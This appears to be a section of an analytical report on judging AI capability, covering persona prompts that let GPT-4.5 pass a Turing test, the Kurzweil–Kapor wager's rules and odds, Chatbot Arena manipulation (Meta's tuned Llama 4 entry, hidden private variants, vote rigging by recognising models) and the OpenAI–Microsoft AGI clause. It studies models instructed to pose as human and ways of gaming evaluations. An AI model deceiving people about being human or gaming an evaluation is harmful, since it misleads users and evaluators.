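The objection to Eugene Goostman's persona also applies to GPT-4.5, which gained 37 percentage points when instructed to act like a shy young person. On this view, the experiment measured how well a model can deceive people when told how, not how intelligent or capable it is.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, whose rules Weizenbaum wrote by hand. A language model with no prompt would admit to being an AI and fail for a trivial reason. They add that a developer could train the persona into a model, which would then need no prompt. These are good arguments against disqualifying a model for having a prompt, but they don't show that its score measures intelligence.

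Jones and Bergen also argue that tricks cannot be enough in a three-party test, because the model must seem more human than the real person beside it. This is partly right, since Eugene's persona excused bad answers, while GPT-4.5 had to answer whatever the judge asked and do it well. But if judges decide on style, slang can win votes even against a real person, as the Finnish experiment suggests. The comparison was also uneven, because the model was coached on how to seem human and the confederates were not. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched the model's score if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

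They also concede that the models' failure without a persona matters. GPT-4.5 was told that it was in a Turing test and what it had to achieve, but it could not work out how to behave. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models may be able to seem human but less able to figure out what that takes.

Segersven and Henttonen's experiment suggests that this limit had weakened by 2026. They described their planned test to the model and had it generate a prompt, instead of writing a persona themselves. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly on a phone, sometimes forgot details, dodged questions and used a little sarcasm. Programmers in the Loebner contests had spent years discovering the same tricks. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue the judges might have used. Since they did not test the model without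 a persona, it is unclear how much the generated prompt helped.

Jones told UC San Diego that, for the models, the Turing test is "a game about lying". The persona prompt belongs in a test of whether a model could impersonate someone in a short online chat, because a fraudster would use one too. It is much harder to justify in a test of reasoning or knowledge, since GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge when it won 36 per cent of its games without the prompt as when it won 73 per cent with it.

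## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager and its rules

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the wager. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). When Long Now launched its betting scheme, Wired reported that it treats all stakes as charitable donations, so neither man can collect the winnings.

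Kurzweil and Kapor wrote the rules together over what Kurzweil later called "months of dialogue". Each had a reason to close any loophole that might help the other. Kurzweil had also sat on the Loebner contest's prize committee until most of its members quit. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he dismisses the contest as a "narrow Turing test" limited to particular subjects, although it had dropped its topic limits in 1995.

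### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on a school exam or win a quiz show, because those depend on recalling facts. He thought impersonating a human was much harder. He argued that people learn mainly through their bodies, senses and feelings, and that most of what they learn this way is never written down. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, so it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked about human experience.

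In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact online. He conceded that a machine would have to invent a life story, which even a person would find harder to defend than a real one, and concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass.

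Language models have since learned mostly from text, the method Kapor expected to fail. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing them. This is evidence against Kapor, but only for short conversations. Many of the judges were making small talk, and a determined judge with two hours could check whether the details of an invented childhood were consistent.

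### The rules and the weaknesses they address

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a trial has three judges, one computer and three human confederates, called foils. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text message, for a total of 24 hours across all judges. The judge then labels each candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

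The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the confederates. The median is the middle of the three judges' ranks, so a computer ranked 1, 3 and 4 has a median of 3.

Most of the rules address a problem that had already affected a Turing test or later would.

| Rule | Weakness it addresses |
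|---|---|
| Two hours with each candidate | Judges with five or seven minutes had little chance to notice repetition and contradictions |
| Judges must answer "human" or "machine" | In 2014 four "unsure" verdicts counted as successes for Eugene Goostman |
| Verdicts and ranks both count | Trusting judges inflate verdicts, while ranking alone produced a Loebner winner every year, however poor |
| The computer must match two of three confederates | A single odd confederate decided the 2010 Loebner Prize |
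| Confederates must try to seem human | A confederate in 1993 misled judges for the sake of an argument |
| Judges must not know the confederates, even by reputation | One hidden human in 2008 was Turing's biographer, whom a judge might have recognised |
| The computer may not include a human | An assistant corrected the spelling of messages sent to PARRY |
| Each bettor has a seat on the committee | The organisers in 2014 chose both the pass mark and the way of counting |
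| Whoever calls an early test pays for it | Annual contests gave weak programs many chances to pass by luck |

The committee has three members, and its main task is to prevent cheating. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, fill two of the seats and choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the foundation appoints a person with a "middle ground" position. The committee selects the judges and confederates, writes their instructions and decides how to break its own deadlocks.

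If either bettor is unavailable, the committee can also change the general rules, but only if it finds them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. "Unfair" could cover a great deal, and the third member would probably decide any argument over whether a trick counts as cheating.

### What the rules leave open

Kurzweil rejected the Eugene Goostman result partly because the program posed as a child with limited English. His own rules let the computer and the confederates invent their histories, and they don't forbid the same persona. Most judges would become suspicious of a program that kept answering "I forgot" for two hours, but the committee would have to decide for itself whether to ban the persona as cheating.

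The rules also set almost no criteria for who should judge. They require only that the committee use its "best judgment", even though Kapor's argument depends on a smart, determined judge and Kurzweil complained about "naïve judges" in 2014.

The rules' definition of a human excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by using an external computer. This would presumably stop judges from running the conversations through an AI classifier, although Zhang and colleagues found that simple classifiers often beat human judges. Read literally, the definition could also exclude anyone who regularly thinks things through with a chatbot, which may make it hard for the committee to find enough eligible candidates by 2029.

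### Three judges are too few

Suppose a program deceives each judge with probability p, independently of the others. It deceives exactly two of the three judges with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so its chance of deceiving at least two is 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.3, a program that most judges would recognise as a machine after two hours still has about a 22 per cent chance of winning the vote.

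The long interviews help because they should make p smaller. If two-hour interviews reduced p to 0.1, the program would win the vote only about 3 per cent of the time. But for a given p, only more judges can reduce the role of luck. With thirty judges and the same two-thirds requirement, a program with p = 0.3 would win the vote less than once in ten thousand trials, but the interviews would take 240 hours instead of 24.

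It is also generous to assume that the judges decide independently, because one committee picks all three and they may share the same mistaken ideas about how machines write. If they always agreed, the program's chance would be 30 per cent instead of 22.

The effect of the rank condition depends on how judges rank a program that has deceived them. Suppose that a judge who recognises the program ranks it last, and a deceived judge is equally likely to give it any of the three higher ranks. A program with p = 0.3 then meets both conditions in about 12 per cent of trials, so the rank condition nearly halves its chances.

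The rules can also fail a good program. A program that judges could not tell from the confederates would be equally likely to get any of the four ranks. If each judge labelled only the last-ranked candidate a machine, the program would win the vote 84 per cent of the time but meet both conditions only 56 per cent of the time.

Repeat trials could fix much of this. A test session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not state how many of them the computer has to pass. The possible readings give very different results if the trials are independent:

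| What the computer must do | Program that deceives each judge 30% of the time | Program judges cannot tell from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single trial | 12% | 56% |
| Pass at least one of three | 33% | 92% |
| Pass at least two of three | 4% | 59% |
| Pass all three | 0.2% | 18% |

Requiring two successful trials out of three keeps most weak programs from passing, but a perfect imitator would still fail about four sessions in ten. More sessions would give it more chances to pass, but the foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. Over three sessions, the perfect imitator would have about a 93 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the weaker program about 12 per cent. If one successful trial were enough to pass a session, the weaker program's chance would rise to about 70 per cent.

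A commenter on the prediction market Manifold noticed the same gap. The rules' introduction describes a computer that judges cannot "reliably" unmask, and the commenter wondered whether the committee would want more data than three people's verdicts. The committee could settle this by announcing the required number of trials before anyone enters a program, because after the first trial each side would know which reading favored it.

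### Will anyone enter a program?

Developers generally train their chatbots to admit to being AI. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argues that nobody will ever train a model to lie as much as this test requires, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose under the rules as written. Kapor does win unless a computer passes before the end of 2029, so a capable model that nobody enters counts the same as a model that fails.

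The objection seems overstated, though, because whoever calls a session can "select or provide" the computer, so the rules do not require a developer to volunteer. Jones and Bergen got models to pose as human with only a written prompt, and anyone can download and retrain one of those models, LLaMa. Keeping up a false identity through two hours of hostile questions may take more than a prompt, but an independent group could attempt the extra training.

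Money may be a bigger obstacle. Three trials would take 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of confederates' time, not counting any work on the program. Whoever calls an early session has to find the funds for it. This rule discourages frivolous attempts, but it could also discourage serious ones, because a $20,000 donation to charity is not much of an incentive.

A willing entrant would also have to hide what its program does better than people. According to Wink's summary of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI now has to "play dumb" because it answers too fast and knows too much to be any one person. In another Manifold comment, a user recalls a suggestion that Kapor would betray the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory over a machine that was obviously too clever to be human. The user disagrees, and Kapor's essay supports the user's view, since Kapor bet on how hard it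 is to imitate a person precisely. But if Kapor won because the machine seemed too clever, his win would not be evidence that machines lacked human-level intelligence.

The two men could also settle the bet without holding the 24 hours of interviews. Traders on Manifold have discussed the possibility that one of the two will concede, in which case Kurzweil's and Kapor's opinions would decide the outcome.

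### What forecasters expect

The wager was still open in June 2026, when 985 traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, put the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at 54 per cent. A smaller Manifold market on the same bet, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60 per cent in July 2025. That market is settled only when the foundation announces the winner of the bet.

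Forecasters on the website Metaculus were much more confident. In October 2025, 525 of them gave an 85 per cent chance of a yes to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The different dates and crowds may explain part of the gap. The forecasters may also have disagreed about whether anyone would hold the test and enter a good program, so neither figure is purely an estimate of what AI will be able to do.

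The related Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is independent of the wager. In October 2025, its estimate was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Manifold quotes Metaculus's definition of an adversarial test as one in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the confederates do their best to show that they are human. Few of the contests since 1991 would qualify, because the organisers often restricted the judges or left the confederates unprepared.

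Metaculus also uses a Turing test as one part of its definition of general AI. The requirement, as quoted by the Longterm Wiki, is a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio. A single demonstration is enough if the site's administrators consider the test well designed. In June 2026, the Metaculus estimate for the first general AI was February 2033. The definition also requires general robotic abilities, so the later date doesn't mean that forecasters expected no machine to pass the Turing test before then.

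## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena is probably the largest contest that people still judge. It had collected more than five million votes by May 2026, according to Arena, the company that runs it, whereas Kurzweil and Kapor's wager depends on three judges. UC Berkeley researchers started Chatbot Arena in May 2023 and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena.

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Unlike judges in a Turing test, voters aren't trying to identify a human, so a model isn't penalized for sounding like an AI. There is also no pass mark, and a model's rank depends on which other models are included. But as in a Turing test, the result depends on the judgments of untrained people, and a developer can win votes by studying what they like.

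The ranking matters a great deal to developers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, call the site the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models, with "enormous sway" over the media, the industry and academic research.

### How votes become scores

The Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method common in sports and online gaming, because ranking them by share of wins would favour those that mostly met weak opponents. The method gives each competitor a positive number π for its strength, and the chance that A beats B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75 per cent of their battles, leaving ties aside. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

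The published scores put these strengths on a logarithmic scale like that of chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 64 per cent of the time. If A is ten points ahead, it should win about 51 per cent of the time, an edge no individual voter would notice.

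The method can compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it infers that A would beat C. This reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that conditions stay the same. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025. A multilingual model that the operators retired early would have missed the battles that suited it best. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

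### Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this was not the version Meta had released. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, attentive testers noticed the difference and found that Meta had described its entry as optimised for conversation.

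The operators responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, they said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, tuned to win human preference. They promised to change their policies and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked far below the experimental one.

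The released model also placed well below second on an index that does not depend on the Arena's voters. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, based on results from many benchmarks. The two rankings cover different models, so their positions are not directly comparable.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

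Meta may not have broken a written rule. The Arena's operators complained about Meta's "interpretation" of their policy, and the announcement did mention an experimental version, though readers could easily miss the phrase. If the Arena measures only which answers people prefer, the tuned model deserved its rank. But many readers would have taken the score as evidence about the model they could download, and for that purpose it was misleading. GPT-4.5's persona raises a similar problem, because a score applies to a model in a particular configuration and people tend to remember only the model's name.

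### Adjusting for length and formatting

LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, had already introduced "style control" in August 2024 to reduce the influence of presentation on scores. It adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. If answers with more bullet points tend to win whichever model wrote them, the calculation attributes some of those wins to the bullet points rather than to the models' strengths, which lowers the scores of models that use many of them.

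The Decoder reports that Meta's experimental entry fell from second to fifth with style control on. That drop is small compared with the gap between the entry and the released version. Ranks are a rough measure of distance, but the comparison suggests that much of the tuned model's advantage came from something other than the four features that style control adjusts for, such as a friendly or enthusiastic tone.

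The adjustment can also discount useful formatting, because a well-placed heading makes a long answer easier to use. The right correction may also depend on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in August 2025 the operators returned to unadjusted scores for models that search the web, after noticing that style affected votes on those models differently.

They have since used the same technique on biases unrelated to the answers' wording. In 2026 they began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. Since May 2026 the calculation has included a term for each of these biases. Such corrections work only for biases that somebody has noticed and can measure.

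### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had also tested many more models than it published. Singh and colleagues combined data on two million battles and 243 models, and regularly collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which enters its own models.

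The Arena let a developer test unreleased models under false names and see their scores privately. The developer could then release the best model and leave the other scores unpublished. Eugene Goostman's makers had benefited from repeated attempts at a fixed pass mark. The Arena ranks models without a pass mark, but extra attempts still help a developer by raising its published score.

Every score depends partly on luck, because it varies with who happened to vote and what they asked. If a company enters ten equally good variants, some will score too high and others too low. These errors roughly cancel out in the average, but the highest score tends to be inflated by good luck. For ten independent, normally distributed scores, the highest is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value.

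A score based on about 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. The gain from luck alone is then:

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and report a much larger gain. Their summary of findings gives an increase of about 100 points in the best score from ten variants. This is inconsistent with their description of the same simulation, which gives a gain of about 50 points from twenty variants. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the noise in the table.

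LMArena, which operates the site, disputed this figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With 3,000 votes, the noise falls to about 6 points and the method in the table gives a gain of about 14, so LMArena's estimate is plausible as the gain from luck alone. The 100-point figure should not be read as a measurement of what happened on the site.

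### Two identical models on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

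LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, since two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits this noise. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the two 32B versions only about 3 per cent of the time, so that gap was probably partly real.

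The practice is easier to defend if the variants really differ. LMArena argues that the site helps developers find their best models, and that a good benchmark should do so. Suppose ten variants differ in true strength with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the noise. The best score will be about 24 points above the average, and about half of that gain will be real. New votes after the release will gradually remove the other half.

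New votes remove a lucky gain faster if the old votes no longer count. If a model gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes, and the operators add 2,000 new votes to the old ones, about 7 points of luck will remain. If they use only the new votes, none will. The real half of the gain survives in either case, but it shows only that the model pleases Arena voters more, and the model may not be better at anything else.

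Willison thought the operators' first reply missed the main point. They had said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, to stop companies from simply reporting their highest test result. Willison objected that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release. The public also never sees the discarded results, which would show how often a company's models turn out well. The operators considered such tuning good for users. The Decoder reports that they wrote that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

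### Practising on old questions

Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. The prompts are valuable because some recur. More than 7 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

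To see how much this could help, the researchers trained three versions of one base model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples. They compared each version with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the version with the most won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, those two versions scored 66.5 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

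LMArena objected that an AI system, not human voters, had judged these comparisons. The experiment therefore can't show how far a model would rise on the live site, but it does show that training on a contest's old questions can improve results on similar questions without broader improvement. Jason Hutchens used the same approach in 1996, when he trained his Loebner entry on transcripts of earlier contests.

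### Rigged votes

Private testing works even if every voter is honest. Dishonest voters can also promote a model if they can tell which answers it wrote. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because models have recognisable habits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that its researchers could identify the models behind anonymous answers with very high accuracy. They told the Arena's operators in August 2024, and the two groups then worked together to estimate how many false votes an attacker would need and to make attacks more expensive.

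*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares casting false votes only in the promoted model's own battles with casting them in other battles too. The second strategy is possible because the Bradley–Terry calculation estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two rivals can affect a third model's rank.

In July 2025 the operators strengthened a filter that discards conversations in which the voter asks the models who they are. It removes less than 4 per cent of votes. They also limited how often the most common prompts count, and in September they began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The filter can't catch someone who recognises a model from its answer to an ordinary question. The check on voting patterns might, but an attacker could try to evade it by also casting some honest votes.

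### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Outsiders who see a published score usually don't know how many other variants the developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, suggest asking how many hidden variants would make the leader's advantage statistically unconvincing.

A lead is measured in standard errors, the typical size of the chance error in the gap between two scores. If a company tested only one model, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the model was the best of 27 whose scores varied independently, the lead must be about 2.7 standard errors. The requirement is lower when the variants' scores tend to rise and fall together, because each extra variant then adds less chance of a lucky high score.

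This matters more on the Arena than on a test with fixed questions, where two identical models that answer in the same way get the same score and entering the second gains nothing. On the Arena, identical models face different voters and prompts, which is how the two copies of Aya Vision came to differ by 17 points. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public Arena battles and found almost no sign that the scores of models from the same company varied together.

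In those data, first place was 2.47 standard errors ahead of second, which is convincing for a single entry but not for the best of 27. Both models came from the same company, so this gap did not decide which company was ahead. Another gap near the top was 3.9 standard errors and remained convincing after every correction. Meta's experimental model was in the top ten, but it led the next model by only one standard error, which would be too little to be convincing even without any hidden testing.

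Yang and Chen's main audit covered a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. They examined 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if neither developer had tested hidden variants. Private testing is therefore only part of the problem with close rankings.

They recommend that leaderboard operators ask each developer how many candidates it had and whether it fixed the list before seeing any results. Another remedy is to choose the model using one set of data and score it using another. This keeps the luck involved in choosing the model out of the published score, and no one has to trust the developer's count.

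### The rules in force now

The operators have adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, compares with their recommendations as follows:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the results of private tests privately |
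| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No equal shares |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

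To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be generally available to the public worldwide, or its developer must publicly promise to make it available within two weeks. In the second case, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses what Meta did in April 2025.

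A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the result. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time.

If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models at once, and only until 2,000 new votes arrived. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

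Arena also shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the scores. This makes ties easier to see but does not correct for hidden testing, because an ordinary confidence interval is calculated without the scores a developer discarded. The policy does not require Arena or the developer to disclose how many private variants the developer tested before choosing the one on the leaderboard.

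## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let a panel of experts decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If the panel confirmed that it had, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue worth billions of dollars a year.

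The arrangement lasted six months. The companies never named the panel's members. In April 2026, they announced that payments would no longer depend on what OpenAI's technology can do.

### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI published its definition of AGI in April 2018 in its charter, a statement of its mission as a non-profit laboratory. The definition began to have financial consequences in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, against both companies. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract's definition is almost word for word the charter's.

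CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a statement from OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make, like a contest entrant who is also the only judge. The main safeguard was that the board belonged to a non-profit.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information.

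### Defining AGI by profit

In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and the companies reportedly added a financial test. The Information described it in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* calls the test "Sufficient AGI" and adds that the systems did not have to earn the money; OpenAI's board only had to determine, using a method Microsoft approved, that they could.

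The dollar threshold was harder to check than it looks next to a comparison with human workers, because the board would have been relying on a forecast and Microsoft could have refused to approve a method that led to an early declaration of AGI. Profit is also a poor measure of ability because it depends on competition. A mediocre system with few competitors might earn $100 billion, while a much better one might earn little if rivals sold something similar cheaply.

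The required profit could also rise without any change in the technology. GeekWire reports that lawyers at the Musk trial in May 2026 discussed a January 2023 memo that projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If the required profit followed that projection, it would rise to about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four.

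*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that an expert witness for Musk put the total owed to all investors at $275 billion. The reported $100 billion matches neither figure, perhaps because each covers a different group of investors. The memo is good evidence of what Microsoft hoped to make, but it doesn't show that the contract defined AGI by that amount of profit, a claim that still rests on press reports.

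### How the panel came about

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, and an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring being completed by the end of the year. Microsoft could block the change because its 2019 investment had given it approval rights over major decisions, according to court files described by GeekWire. The Decoder reports that Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its access to OpenAI's technology extended beyond 2030. OpenAI also wanted to reduce the 20 per cent of revenue it paid Microsoft.

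According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed the company was nearly able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Nadella proposed a much harder test, annual world economic growth of 10 per cent. The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have moved the threshold further away.

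Both men may have been sincere, but each held the view that suited his company, so neither side had much reason to accept the other as judge.

The companies announced their compromise on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, which would have given it more power than the published terms did. Under those terms, the panel could stop a premature declaration but could not act if OpenAI made none, so the check works only if the developer wants to cross the threshold.

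The stakes for the two companies changed with each version:

| Terms | Who would decide | What OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Control of AGI, which Microsoft's licence excluded | Access to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft approving the method for the profit test | An end to Microsoft's exclusive rights | Exclusive rights, and possibly access to later models |
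| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to the panel | An end to revenue sharing and to Microsoft's exclusive rights | Revenue, exclusive rights and access to confidential research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | No change in payments | No change in payments |

Accounts of the 2023 terms conflict. GeekWire writes that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* also cites a source who said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

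The October agreement made this less important by giving Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's access to research methods, a category that included models OpenAI kept for internal use, would still end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The revenue share had no such end date, so most of the money depended on the panel. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, and 20 per cent of that is about $4 billion. The agreement spread the payments over a longer period, so each year's payment may have been smaller. Microsoft would also have recovered part of any loss through its stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI. If OpenAI kept $4 billion, Microsoft's share would be worth roughly $1.1 billion, leaving Microsoft about $2.9 billion worse off for each year of lost payments.

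### What the companies did not publish

The October announcement did not define AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* also criticized the companies for publishing no criteria and no names. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work. Turing-test contests have had disputes over each of these missing details. The contract may have settled them privately, and the companies have no duty to publish their agreement.

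The companies did not say who would choose the panel or what "independent" meant. Many of the people best qualified to judge AGI have worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor. Kurzweil and Kapor had reduced this problem by sharing control of their committee. The choice of judges can matter even when nobody is biased, as it did when adults and schoolboys ranked the 2011 Loebner finalists very differently.

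It was also unclear whether the experts would test the system themselves or only read results that OpenAI had selected. The first Loebner contest had kept judges from asking the most revealing questions, and Meta had shown the Arena's voters a different model from the one it released. OpenAI would have had good reason to show the panel its strongest system, with the best elicitation it could devise. Whether that was fair would depend on whether AGI meant the best system OpenAI could build or one that customers could use.

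The charter's definition gives little help with the standard of proof. "Most economically valuable work" could mean more than half of all tasks, jobs or wages. Suppose a system did 60 per cent of tasks better than people, but nearly every job included something it could not do, such as visiting a customer. The system would pass if the panel counted tasks and fail if the panel counted jobs. The panel would also have needed a rule for split votes and undecided members. Eugene Goostman passed in 2014 only because the contest's organisers counted "unsure" verdicts as successes.

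The companies also published no way to appeal and no limit on how soon OpenAI could try again after a refusal. Kurzweil and Kapor had discouraged repeated attempts by making whoever called for an early test pay for it. Appeals need a record, such as the transcripts that exposed wrong verdicts at the 2008 Loebner contest. If the AGI panel had given only a yes or no, Microsoft would have had little to challenge.

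### From "unchanged" to "independent of technology progress"

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

The statement confirms that the contract defined AGI, but not which definition it used. According to GeekWire, the October restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. A test based on the maximum profit owed to investors would therefore no longer have worked, at least for Microsoft, because its profit had no maximum. This makes the charter's wording more likely, though the companies could have written a new definition.

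Two months later, on 27 April, the two companies announced different terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through other cloud companies.

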